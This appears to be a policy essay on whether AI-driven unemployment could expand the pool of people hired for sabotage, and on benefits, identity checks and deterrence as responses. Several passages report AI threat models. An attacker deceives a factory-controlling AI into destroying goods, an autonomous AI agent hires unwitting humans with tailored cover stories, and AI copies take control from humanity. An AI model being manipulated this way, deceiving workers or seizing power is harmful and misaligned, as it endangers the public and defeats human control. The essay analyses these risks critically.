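If AI replaces the staff, an attacker can target the AI instead, because it now has the staff's access. Carlini describes an attacker who convinces the AI controlling a factory's robots that the factory makes poison meant for millions of people, so the robots destroy the products. No message would persuade every human worker to do that at once. An attacker who bribes people has to approach them one at a time, but a trick that works on one copy of a model may work on all of them.

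### When nobody has to agree

The routes above are dangerous because somebody may agree to do harm, or a machine may help them do it. By contrast, a person trying to seize or keep power over a whole country needs soldiers, police and officials to go along with it. Amodei argues that the need for people to carry out orders limits today's autocracies, since people "often have limits in how inhumane they are willing to be". Armed drones and AI surveillance could remove that limit. He thinks misuse of AI to seize power probably deserves substantially more worry than misuse by individuals and small groups, and that the worst outcome is a global totalitarian dictatorship.

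Carlini gives a similar account. Rulers have to keep some of the people under them happy, and he puts this group at 10% to 20% of the population in an autocracy. If AI can do the policing and the bookkeeping, a tiny fraction may be enough. For example, a government that wanted to follow a dissident in 1900 needed a team of people, any of whom could refuse or tell a newspaper, while a language model reading everyone's messages would do neither.

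Nobody has yet taken over a country this way. The fighting in Ukraine shows what armed drones can do, but as Amodei notes, they are not fully autonomous and are only a small part of what may become possible.

A ruler who still needed people to serve as police and guards might find it easier to recruit them during mass unemployment. Once machines could do that work, unemployment would make little difference to recruitment. It would still help the ruler, though, because workers nobody needs can't pressure a government by striking.

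### Why hired labour could still matter

Software can plan a physical attack, but a person or machine has to carry it out. Even Russia, which has drones and skilled hackers, pays strangers to set fires in its sabotage campaign in Europe. An AI agent acting on its own needs people even more, because it can't rent a van without a driver or sign a lease in its own name.

Most people an AI system hired would not have to meet it or know what it was. Amodei doubts that an AI system would need a physical presence to exercise control, since people already do a lot for others they have never met. A remote employee who has dealt with a manager only by email might not notice if software replaced the manager.

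Deception also widens the pool of workers, since people who would refuse a whole plan may do parts of it that look harmless. AI could make a plan easier to split up, because it can write a believable cover story for each worker and keep the stories consistent.

Attackers could also combine hired labour with the other routes. A lone attacker with good instructions may still need someone to collect a delivery, and a cybercriminal may need people to withdraw stolen cash. These workers don't need skills. They only need to be present, and either willing to help or unaware of the plan. Unemployment could therefore make a dangerous plan slightly easier to carry out without being its main cause.

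### Why it could matter less

The most harmful plans have rarely failed because too few people were willing to help. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers and some capable scientists. It killed 14 people with the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but according to Amodei, it was not able to make a contagious biological weapon. More followers without scientific training would not have changed that.

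Involving more people also makes it more likely that someone will reveal the plan. Carlini considers this an important reason why lone individuals seldom cause great harm today. Most serious attacks need several kinds of expertise, so the attacker has to find willing accomplices, any of whom might go to the police or get caught. An AI model that supplies the missing expertise removes the need for those accomplices. Carlini expects safeguards to help only partly, because users can trick models or give an innocent reason for a harmful request.

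A buyer's choice between a person and a machine can be written as a comparison of costs. Let P be what the person charges, t the chance that they report the buyer, L what a report would cost the buyer, and C the cost of having a machine do the task. The buyer saves money by hiring the person if

P + t × L < C.

Suppose a person charges $500 for a job and there is a 5% chance that they report the buyer, who would then lose the equivalent of $20,000. The buyer's expected cost is $1,500. If unemployment lowers the pay to $230, the expected cost falls to $1,230. At either rate, the buyer would use software for a phishing campaign that it can run for $50 and hire a person for a physical errand that would otherwise take a $10,000 robot. Unemployment changes the decision only if the software or robot costs between $1,230 and $1,500.

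The same comparison helps explain why Russia hires so many people. An officer in Moscow loses little when a recruit in Warsaw goes to the police, so L is close to zero and even a fairly cheap machine may not be worth buying. A criminal who lives in the same city as the recruit has much more to lose.

Cheaper machines could reduce the demand for accomplices at the same time as automation increases the supply. But cheaper labour might also lead a buyer to order several attacks instead of one. A person can also be useful as a scapegoat, since the police can arrest a hired worker and may then stop looking for the buyer.

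### A dangerous middle period

How far machines replace accomplices depends on the order in which they learn to do different kinds of work. Language models already do many tasks that people perform on computers, while robots still struggle with ordinary physical work such as climbing a stranger's stairs with a parcel. There may be a period of years in which AI has taken many desk jobs but can't yet take the physical ones. The argument about unemployment would be strongest then, because three conditions would hold together:

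- Many former office workers would need money.
- AI agents would be good enough to plan operations and manage the people who carry them out.
- Buyers would still have no cheap substitute for human hands.

Harmful errands might also be harder to notice. Honest businesses run largely by AI would need people to inspect buildings, meet customers and move goods. A message from an unknown agent offering $30 to photograph a loading bay would seem normal to the person who received it and to the police.

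Carlini's essay supports parts of this argument, though he doesn't make it himself. In March 2025, he reported that AI was already doing serious harm to the work of artists, copy-editors and translators, while taxi drivers were "maybe safe" for a few more years. He gave at least a 10% chance that US unemployment would exceed 10% within five years unless governments or society intervened. As an example of progress in physical work, he cited Waymo, whose self-driving taxis went from 10,000 trips a week in November 2023 to 150,000 a year later. Even if that growth had continued, he thought Waymo would need at least three more years to overtake Uber.

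A serious objection is that the physical work robots can't do includes lawful jobs. If companies still need people to drive, repair, clean and care for patients, displaced office workers can apply for those jobs. In Becker's model, a bookkeeper who earned $120 a day and now earns $80 as a courier has lost $40 of lawful pay, so has much less reason to accept harmful work than someone who has lost all $120. The courier would also lose the new job by going to prison.

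How well this protects people depends on how many such jobs there are. If AI makes the economy grow quickly, employers may compete for anyone who can do physical work, and anyone paying for harmful work would have to outbid them. If millions of office workers apply and demand hardly grows, pay could collapse for everyone in these jobs, including the people who already do them. Some displaced workers would also be too old or too ill to do the work, or would live too far away.

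The middle period could also be short. Amodei expects that powerful AI could take control of existing robots and speed up the design of new ones. But he notes that the physical world may limit how fast AI can act, and companies would still have to build and deliver the robots. Cheap robots would remove the reason to hire accomplices, but attackers who used them would no longer risk an accomplice going to the police.

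### How unemployment ranks among AI risks

Four writers who discuss both job loss and worse dangers place unemployment quite differently, partly because they rank risks by different standards.

Holden Karnofsky ranks AI risks by how long their consequences could last. In his Cold Takes essay, he calls mass unemployment and the unrest it might cause a real concern. But he writes that if AI's biggest problems were of this kind, he would probably still be working to help people in low-income countries, because predictions often fail and civilisation has survived world wars and other upheavals without coming very close to collapse. He gives priority to the risk of AI systems taking control from humanity, which could matter for billions of years.

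In his scenario, the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equivalent to 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies would need human allies mainly for what software can't do, such as owning property on paper. A few well-placed people might be enough, so even a takeover that relied on human help would not need a large pool of unemployed people.

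Carlini ranks the risks of AI by timing and likelihood, placing them on a spectrum according to how capable AI must be to cause them. Mass phishing needs models little better than those of early 2025, mass surveillance needs slightly better ones, and mass unemployment needs ones "quite a bit" better. Human extinction and catastrophic attacks by individuals come later. He therefore thinks people should begin with the nearer risks, and that policies against them would also help with the worst ones. If his order is right, governments will have AI surveillance before unemployment becomes massive. People paying for harm would then have more people to hire but would find it harder to contact them secretly.

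Amodei divides the risks into five categories by who or what causes the harm: AI systems acting on their own goals, misuse for destruction, misuse for seizing power, economic disruption, and indirect effects of rapid change. Mass unemployment falls under economic disruption, which he introduces as the danger that remains if AI poses none of the first three threats and takes part peacefully in the economy. This division is useful for listing problems, but it can hide how they connect, since a person who lost a job to peaceful AI could become an accomplice in misuse for destruction.

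Grace (2026), in *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same*, rejects such a sharp division. She argues that if AI agents can do everything better than people and have different goals, people will lose the ability to direct the world towards their own ends. Job loss would be the most visible part of this, but people would also do worse at investing, politics and persuasion, because it isn't plausible that they would be useless as workers and still successful at everything else. AI could then ruin humanity through ordinary competition, without violence.

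Grace accepts that mass unemployment and human extinction could each happen without the other. AI that cared about people in the right way might leave them jobless but safe, and an extremely capable AI might exterminate people who still had jobs. If people lost only their jobs, she expects an "excruciating upheaval on a massive scale", but probably not extinction.

Her argument is about AI that outperforms people at everything and so would have little need to hire them. The argument about paid harm concerns an earlier stage, when unemployment might be 10% or 20% and anyone who wants a warehouse burned still has to find a person to do it.

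## What would reduce the risk?

Governments could give displaced workers more money, make it harder for buyers to find and pay people, or catch more of those who accept. The evidence is best for the first approach. In the hypothetical city where a fifth of adults have no work and r is 3, 14,000 people would do a certain harmful task. If support were generous enough to make people without work no more willing than anyone else (r = 1), that number would fall by 29%, to 10,000. Reducing it further would take measures that act on hiring or punishment.

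### Money for people without work

Unemployment benefits in Brazil seem to have prevented crime for as long as they lasted. An American study of Supplemental Security Income (SSI), which pays cash to poor people with disabilities, covers a longer period. When children who receive SSI turn 18, the government checks whether they qualify under the adult rules. It removes about 40% of them, who lose nearly $10,000 a year.

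In *Does Welfare Prevent Crime?*, Deshpande and Mueller-Smith used a change in the law on 22 August 1996 to measure the effect of welfare on crime. Young people who turned 18 after that date faced a review, while nearly all those who turned 18 earlier moved to adult benefits without one. People born a few weeks apart should otherwise be much alike.

Over the next two decades, losing SSI raised the average number of criminal charges from 2.04 to 2.50 per person. Charges for crimes that bring in money, such as theft, fraud and drug dealing, rose by 60%, compared with 10% for other crimes. The chance of being in prison in a given year rose from 4.7% to 7.6%. The study also covers women, unlike the main layoff studies. Their chance of being in prison more than tripled, from 0.7% to 2.4%.

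Losing SSI raised the share of people charged with a money-making crime by 9.3 percentage points, but raised the share with steady work at minimum-wage level by only 4.4 points. The effect on crime was at least as large during the recession that began in 2007. About a third of the increase in money-making charges from then on came from people who had held lawful jobs and had never faced a charge. They had apparently coped with losing SSI until jobs became scarce.

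For each person removed, the government saved about $49,000 over two decades, including extra tax revenue, but spent $41,000 more on police, courts and prisons. Deshpande and Mueller-Smith put the cost to victims at a further $85,600.

These young people don't represent laid-off office workers well. All had disabilities and came from poor families, and nearly 40% of recent SSI recipients like them face criminal charges or worse as adults. Benefits also don't reduce crime in every group. In randomised trials in the 1970s, payments to people leaving prison increased reoffending, probably because the payments discouraged work.

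The Great Depression is a closer parallel to mass unemployment. In *Striking at the Roots of Crime*, Johnson, Kantor and Fishback (2007) collected crime and relief figures for 81 large American cities from 1930 to 1940. In a larger group of 114 cities, relief spending rose from $1.54 per person in 1930 to $19.70 in 1934, in 1935 dollars. They compared each city with itself over time and controlled for national changes, local employment, police spending, the end of Prohibition and the weather.

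Cities that spent 10% more on relief had about 1.5% less property crime. This could understate the effect, because officials may have sent more money to places where crime was rising. To address this, Johnson and colleagues used two influences on relief spending that should not have affected crime directly: a city's past loyalty to the Democratic Party, and months of rain heavy enough to stop outdoor relief projects. The results were too imprecise to settle the question, and among property crimes only the fall in burglary was statistically clear.

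Work relief, which paid people for jobs on public projects, seemed to reduce property crime about 2.6 times as much per dollar as direct relief, which didn't require work. Johnson and colleagues think the jobs left people less time to commit crimes. But able-bodied men generally couldn't get direct relief, so work relief may also have looked more effective because it went to the people most likely to offend. In the 35 cities with complete records, the two kinds of relief had nearly the same effect.

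President Franklin Roosevelt called crime prevention "an important by-product" of relief. That description fits, because preventing one property crime took about $94,000 of relief spending in 2000 dollars. Removing young people from SSI saved the government little because many of them were already close to committing crimes. Most displaced workers are not that close, so helping them would probably prevent fewer crimes per dollar than keeping those young people on SSI.

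### Temporary benefits and permanent job loss

American unemployment insurance is designed for people who will soon find another job. Most states pay it for up to 26 weeks, but Florida, Kentucky and North Carolina pay it for only 12, according to Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*. Benefits in Florida and Arizona replace less than 15% of average weekly wages. In 2022, official figures showed that almost three quarters of unemployed people who might have qualified did not apply.

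Arrests in Brazil jumped after benefit payments stopped, which suggests that a benefit that ends before people find work may only postpone the danger. If AI ended a whole occupation, many people could run out of benefits in the same month and then compete for the same few jobs. Young people looking for their first job usually get no benefits, because they haven't earned enough to qualify.

In October 2026, the Democratic senator Ron Wyden introduced a bill to deal with some of these problems. It would extend benefits to 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5%, create an allowance for people outside the insurance system, such as gig workers, and pay people displaced by technology for up to 26 more weeks while they retrain (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*). Wyden also proposed a tax on data centres to help pay for support. Nationally, 8.5%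 would mean about 14.6 million people out of work, more than twice as many as in November 2026, so the longer benefits might not start until a crisis was well under way.

Blake thought the bill had little chance in a Republican-controlled Senate. Democrats have since won control of the next Congress, but they would have to reintroduce the bill.

AI Frontiers' *We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025) proposes a separate fund for AI job losses that would cover freelancers as well as employees and charge companies more if they use more AI. People who earned over $400,000 a year within five years of receiving help would pay some of it back. The article concedes that the charge could discourage small firms from adopting AI, and it doesn't estimate what the fund would cost.

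Deciding who qualifies would be difficult, since employers can blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway or deny its role to avoid a higher charge. Paying everyone who loses a job would be simpler, but it would still leave out people who never got a job.

Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* includes federal wage insurance, which makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. If a bookkeeper who earned $120 a day now earns $80 as a courier, covering half the gap would add $20 a day. Unemployment benefits usually stop when people find a job, but wage insurance adds to their pay from lawful work, so it should raise the amount they would ask to do harmful work. It doesn't help people who can't find a job.

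### Public jobs and basic income

A public job would more directly raise the price people ask for harmful work. Main Street Independent's *AI job-loss warnings renew interest in a federal job guarantee* (2026) describes a resolution by Representative Ayanna Pressley for locally run jobs that pay at least $25 an hour. In the earlier example, a person who had lost a $120-a-day job would do a certain harmful task for $200. If they could earn $200 in an eight-hour day at a public job instead, they would want at least $400. Full-time pay would be $52,000 a year per person, or $520 billion for 10 million people, not counting managers and materials.

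Edwards (2026) suggests letting people choose public employment instead of unemployment benefits. But she thinks health insurance is the main obstacle to any long-term programme, because many Americans get it through their employer and face very high costs when they lose their job. A person with a sick child may need money badly even while benefits cover the rent.

A universal basic income would give everyone regular cash without conditions. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Amodei favours some kind of long-term support for much of the workforce if AI permanently reduces demand for labour, and has suggested funding it through taxes on the relevant companies or on capital gains. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, no longer thinks fixed cash payments alone would be enough and would rather give people a share in the wealth AI creates.

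One objection to a basic income is its cost. Pilot programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area paid about $1,300 a month for a year, according to Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026). Paying that to all of the roughly 270 million American adults would cost about $4.2 trillion a year, before any savings on other benefits. Paying only those now unemployed would cost about $108 billion a year.

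Corinth and Joshua Bandoch (2026) object in *Universal Basic Income Could Worsen Inflation and Reduce Employment* that universal payments could also revive inflation and weaken the incentive to work. Solon and Gramm object more broadly that past programmes for displaced workers did little for them and raised costs for everyone else.

Supporters of basic income reply that cash payments in Stockton, California, and Alaska's yearly oil dividend did not discourage people from working (Mureithi, 2026, *Universal Basic Income Is Coming. AI Forced the Conversation*). Stockton paid $500 a month for two years, and Alaska usually pays between $1,000 and $2,000 a year. Few people could give up a job for either amount, so these programmes are weak evidence of how people would respond to a payment large enough to live on.

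A basic income is an inefficient way to shrink the pool of people willing to do harmful work, because most of the money would go to people with jobs. But it would reach people who have never worked, and they could keep it if they found a job.

National programmes protect only the people they cover. Mureithi points to Kenya, India, Nigeria and the Philippines, where many people do outsourced office work that AI could take over. People who pay for harmful work can already recruit abroad, as Russia does in Moldova and Serbia. Even if America had a generous programme, they could hire in countries where people have less to fall back on.

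### Checks on hiring and payment

Measures that act on hiring can affect everyone willing to do harmful work for pay, including people with jobs. A task site could check the identity of whoever posts a job, or of the person responsible for the AI agent if an agent posts it. The European Union's Digital Services Act already requires online marketplaces to collect identity and payment details from traders who sell to consumers. Similar checks on people who hire would not need a new kind of system.

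Verifying buyers' names would make workers' reports more useful to the police, which would raise the risk for buyers. It would also protect honest workers from employers who don't pay. But intelligence services can use stolen identities or pay people to lend theirs, and many buyers recruit through Telegram, friends or prisons, where nobody runs identity checks. Such checks would probably do most to stop careless criminals and to help police reconstruct what an AI agent did. They would work better alongside task screening, which can detect crude fraud but not a plan split into tasks that each look innocent.

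Payments can also be traced. Under the international standard, cryptocurrency exchanges have to pass on the names of the sender and recipient for transfers above $1,000, but many disposable agents earn less than that for a job. EU rules cover transfers of any size, though people can still move coins between private wallets without an exchange.

Screening for suspicious payments would create many false alarms. Suppose 100 of every million small payments for odd jobs are for serious crimes, and a bank's software catches 90% of these but also stops 1% of honest payments. It would correctly stop 90 payments and wrongly stop about 10,000. Each mistake would delay someone's pay, perhaps when their rent is due. Requiring every worker to show official papers could also shut out refugees, leaving them with fewer legal ways to earn money.

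Messaging services could remove accounts that users report for recruiting and keep the records police need to trace them. In 2024, Telegram changed its policy so that it could give authorities the phone numbers and internet addresses of criminal suspects in response to valid legal requests. These measures mainly affect people under suspicion. Scanning everyone's private messages would be far more intrusive and would weaken the encryption that journalists and dissidents rely on. It also might not work well, because a message like "drop this parcel at the station for €50" could come from a saboteur or from someone who needs an ordinary delivery.

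Krook proposes legal duties for users, developers and workers. These would add legal pressure at the same stage, though the duty of care for workers could also hurt honest people.

### Catching people and warning them

In Becker's model, doubling the chance of conviction deters a person who doesn't mind risk as much as doubling the punishment. If the chance is 5% and the punishment is equivalent to losing $6,000, doubling either raises the minimum pay the person would accept by $300. The criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed the research on actual offenders in 2013 and concluded that the chance of being caught matters more than the severity of the punishment. He found little reason to think that making already long sentences longer deters many people.

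Longer sentences may deter people less than a higher chance of being caught. In Florida, punishments become much harsher when offenders turn 18 and face adult courts, but the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary found that offending fell by only about 2% at that birthday. One explanation is that people care less about years in the distant future. If each year in prison counts for 20% less than the year before, a ten-year sentence feels only 33% worse than a five-year one, while doubling the chance of capture doubles the expected punishment.

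Severe sentences can deter people who know exactly what sentence they face. Under California's three-strikes law, people with two serious convictions could receive 25 years to life for another felony. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok estimated that this threat reduced felony arrests in that group by 17% to 20%. Most disposable agents have no criminal record, so they may have little idea what sentence they risk. Buyers who hire them from abroad have little to fear from severe sentences.

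Telling possible recruits what they risk could help. In 2025, German security agencies used social media to warn people against becoming disposable agents. Ukraine's security service and police have run a similar campaign since late 2024, with a chatbot for reporting recruiters. Britain's warning of November 2026, by contrast, was for companies that might be attacked.

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether such campaigns reduce recruitment. A rise in reports would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that more people were refusing offers or that recruiters were making more offers. Governments could test the campaigns by starting them in some regions before others and comparing both reports and arrests. They should also check for harm, since an advert that mentions the pay might tell some people about work they hadn't known existed.

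Warnings could more than offset the effect of mass unemployment if they led enough people to report offers. In the hypothetical city, where 5% of people would report an offer, mass unemployment raised a buyer's chance of hiring someone before anyone goes to the police from 18% to 22%. If warnings doubled the reporting rate to 10%, that chance would fall to 12%. Warnings could also give unwitting workers a reason to be suspicious.

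### Is it fair to treat jobless people as a threat?

The argument can sound like an accusation against people who have already lost their income. Almost all of them would refuse to hurt anyone for money, but a government that saw them as possible saboteurs might start to watch them. That fear is reasonable, since a 2025 British law lets the government require banks to check welfare recipients' accounts for signs that they don't qualify. The law is meant to prevent fraud and error, but a government could extend similar checks to people it considered a security risk.

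Watching jobless people would also be a poor way to find accomplices. In the hypothetical city, 6,000 of the 200,000 people without work would do the harmful task, and so would 8,000 of the 800,000 people with work. Police who watched only jobless people would be watching 194,000 who would refuse, and would miss most of those who would accept. People who feel that the police distrust them may also be less willing to report an offer.

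A defender of the argument can reply that most of the measures help people without work. Longer benefits and public jobs give them money, and identity checks on employers make odd jobs safer. But longer prison sentences and new liability for workers would fall mainly on the people recruiters target.

The reason a government gives for helping displaced workers also matters. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* argues that the central aim of AI policy should be the economic dignity of workers and their families. On that view, displaced workers deserve help whether or not they might become dangerous. Help that depends on the danger could end when officials decide the danger has passed, or go first to whoever seems most threatening.

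Several measures would be worth having even if mass unemployment added nothing to the supply of people willing to do harm. Benefits that last through a slump and cover people looking for their first job would prevent hardship and probably some ordinary crime. Health insurance that doesn't depend on having a job would help anyone who loses one. Checks on people who post tasks would reduce fraud, and warnings to recruits would help counter the sabotage already happening in Europe.

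A basic income costs too much to justify mainly as a way to keep people from doing harmful work, so the case for it has to rest on reducing poverty or sharing the wealth that AI creates. Scanning private messages or monitoring people because they are out of work would be hard to defend even if mass unemployment did make more people willing to do harmful work for pay.
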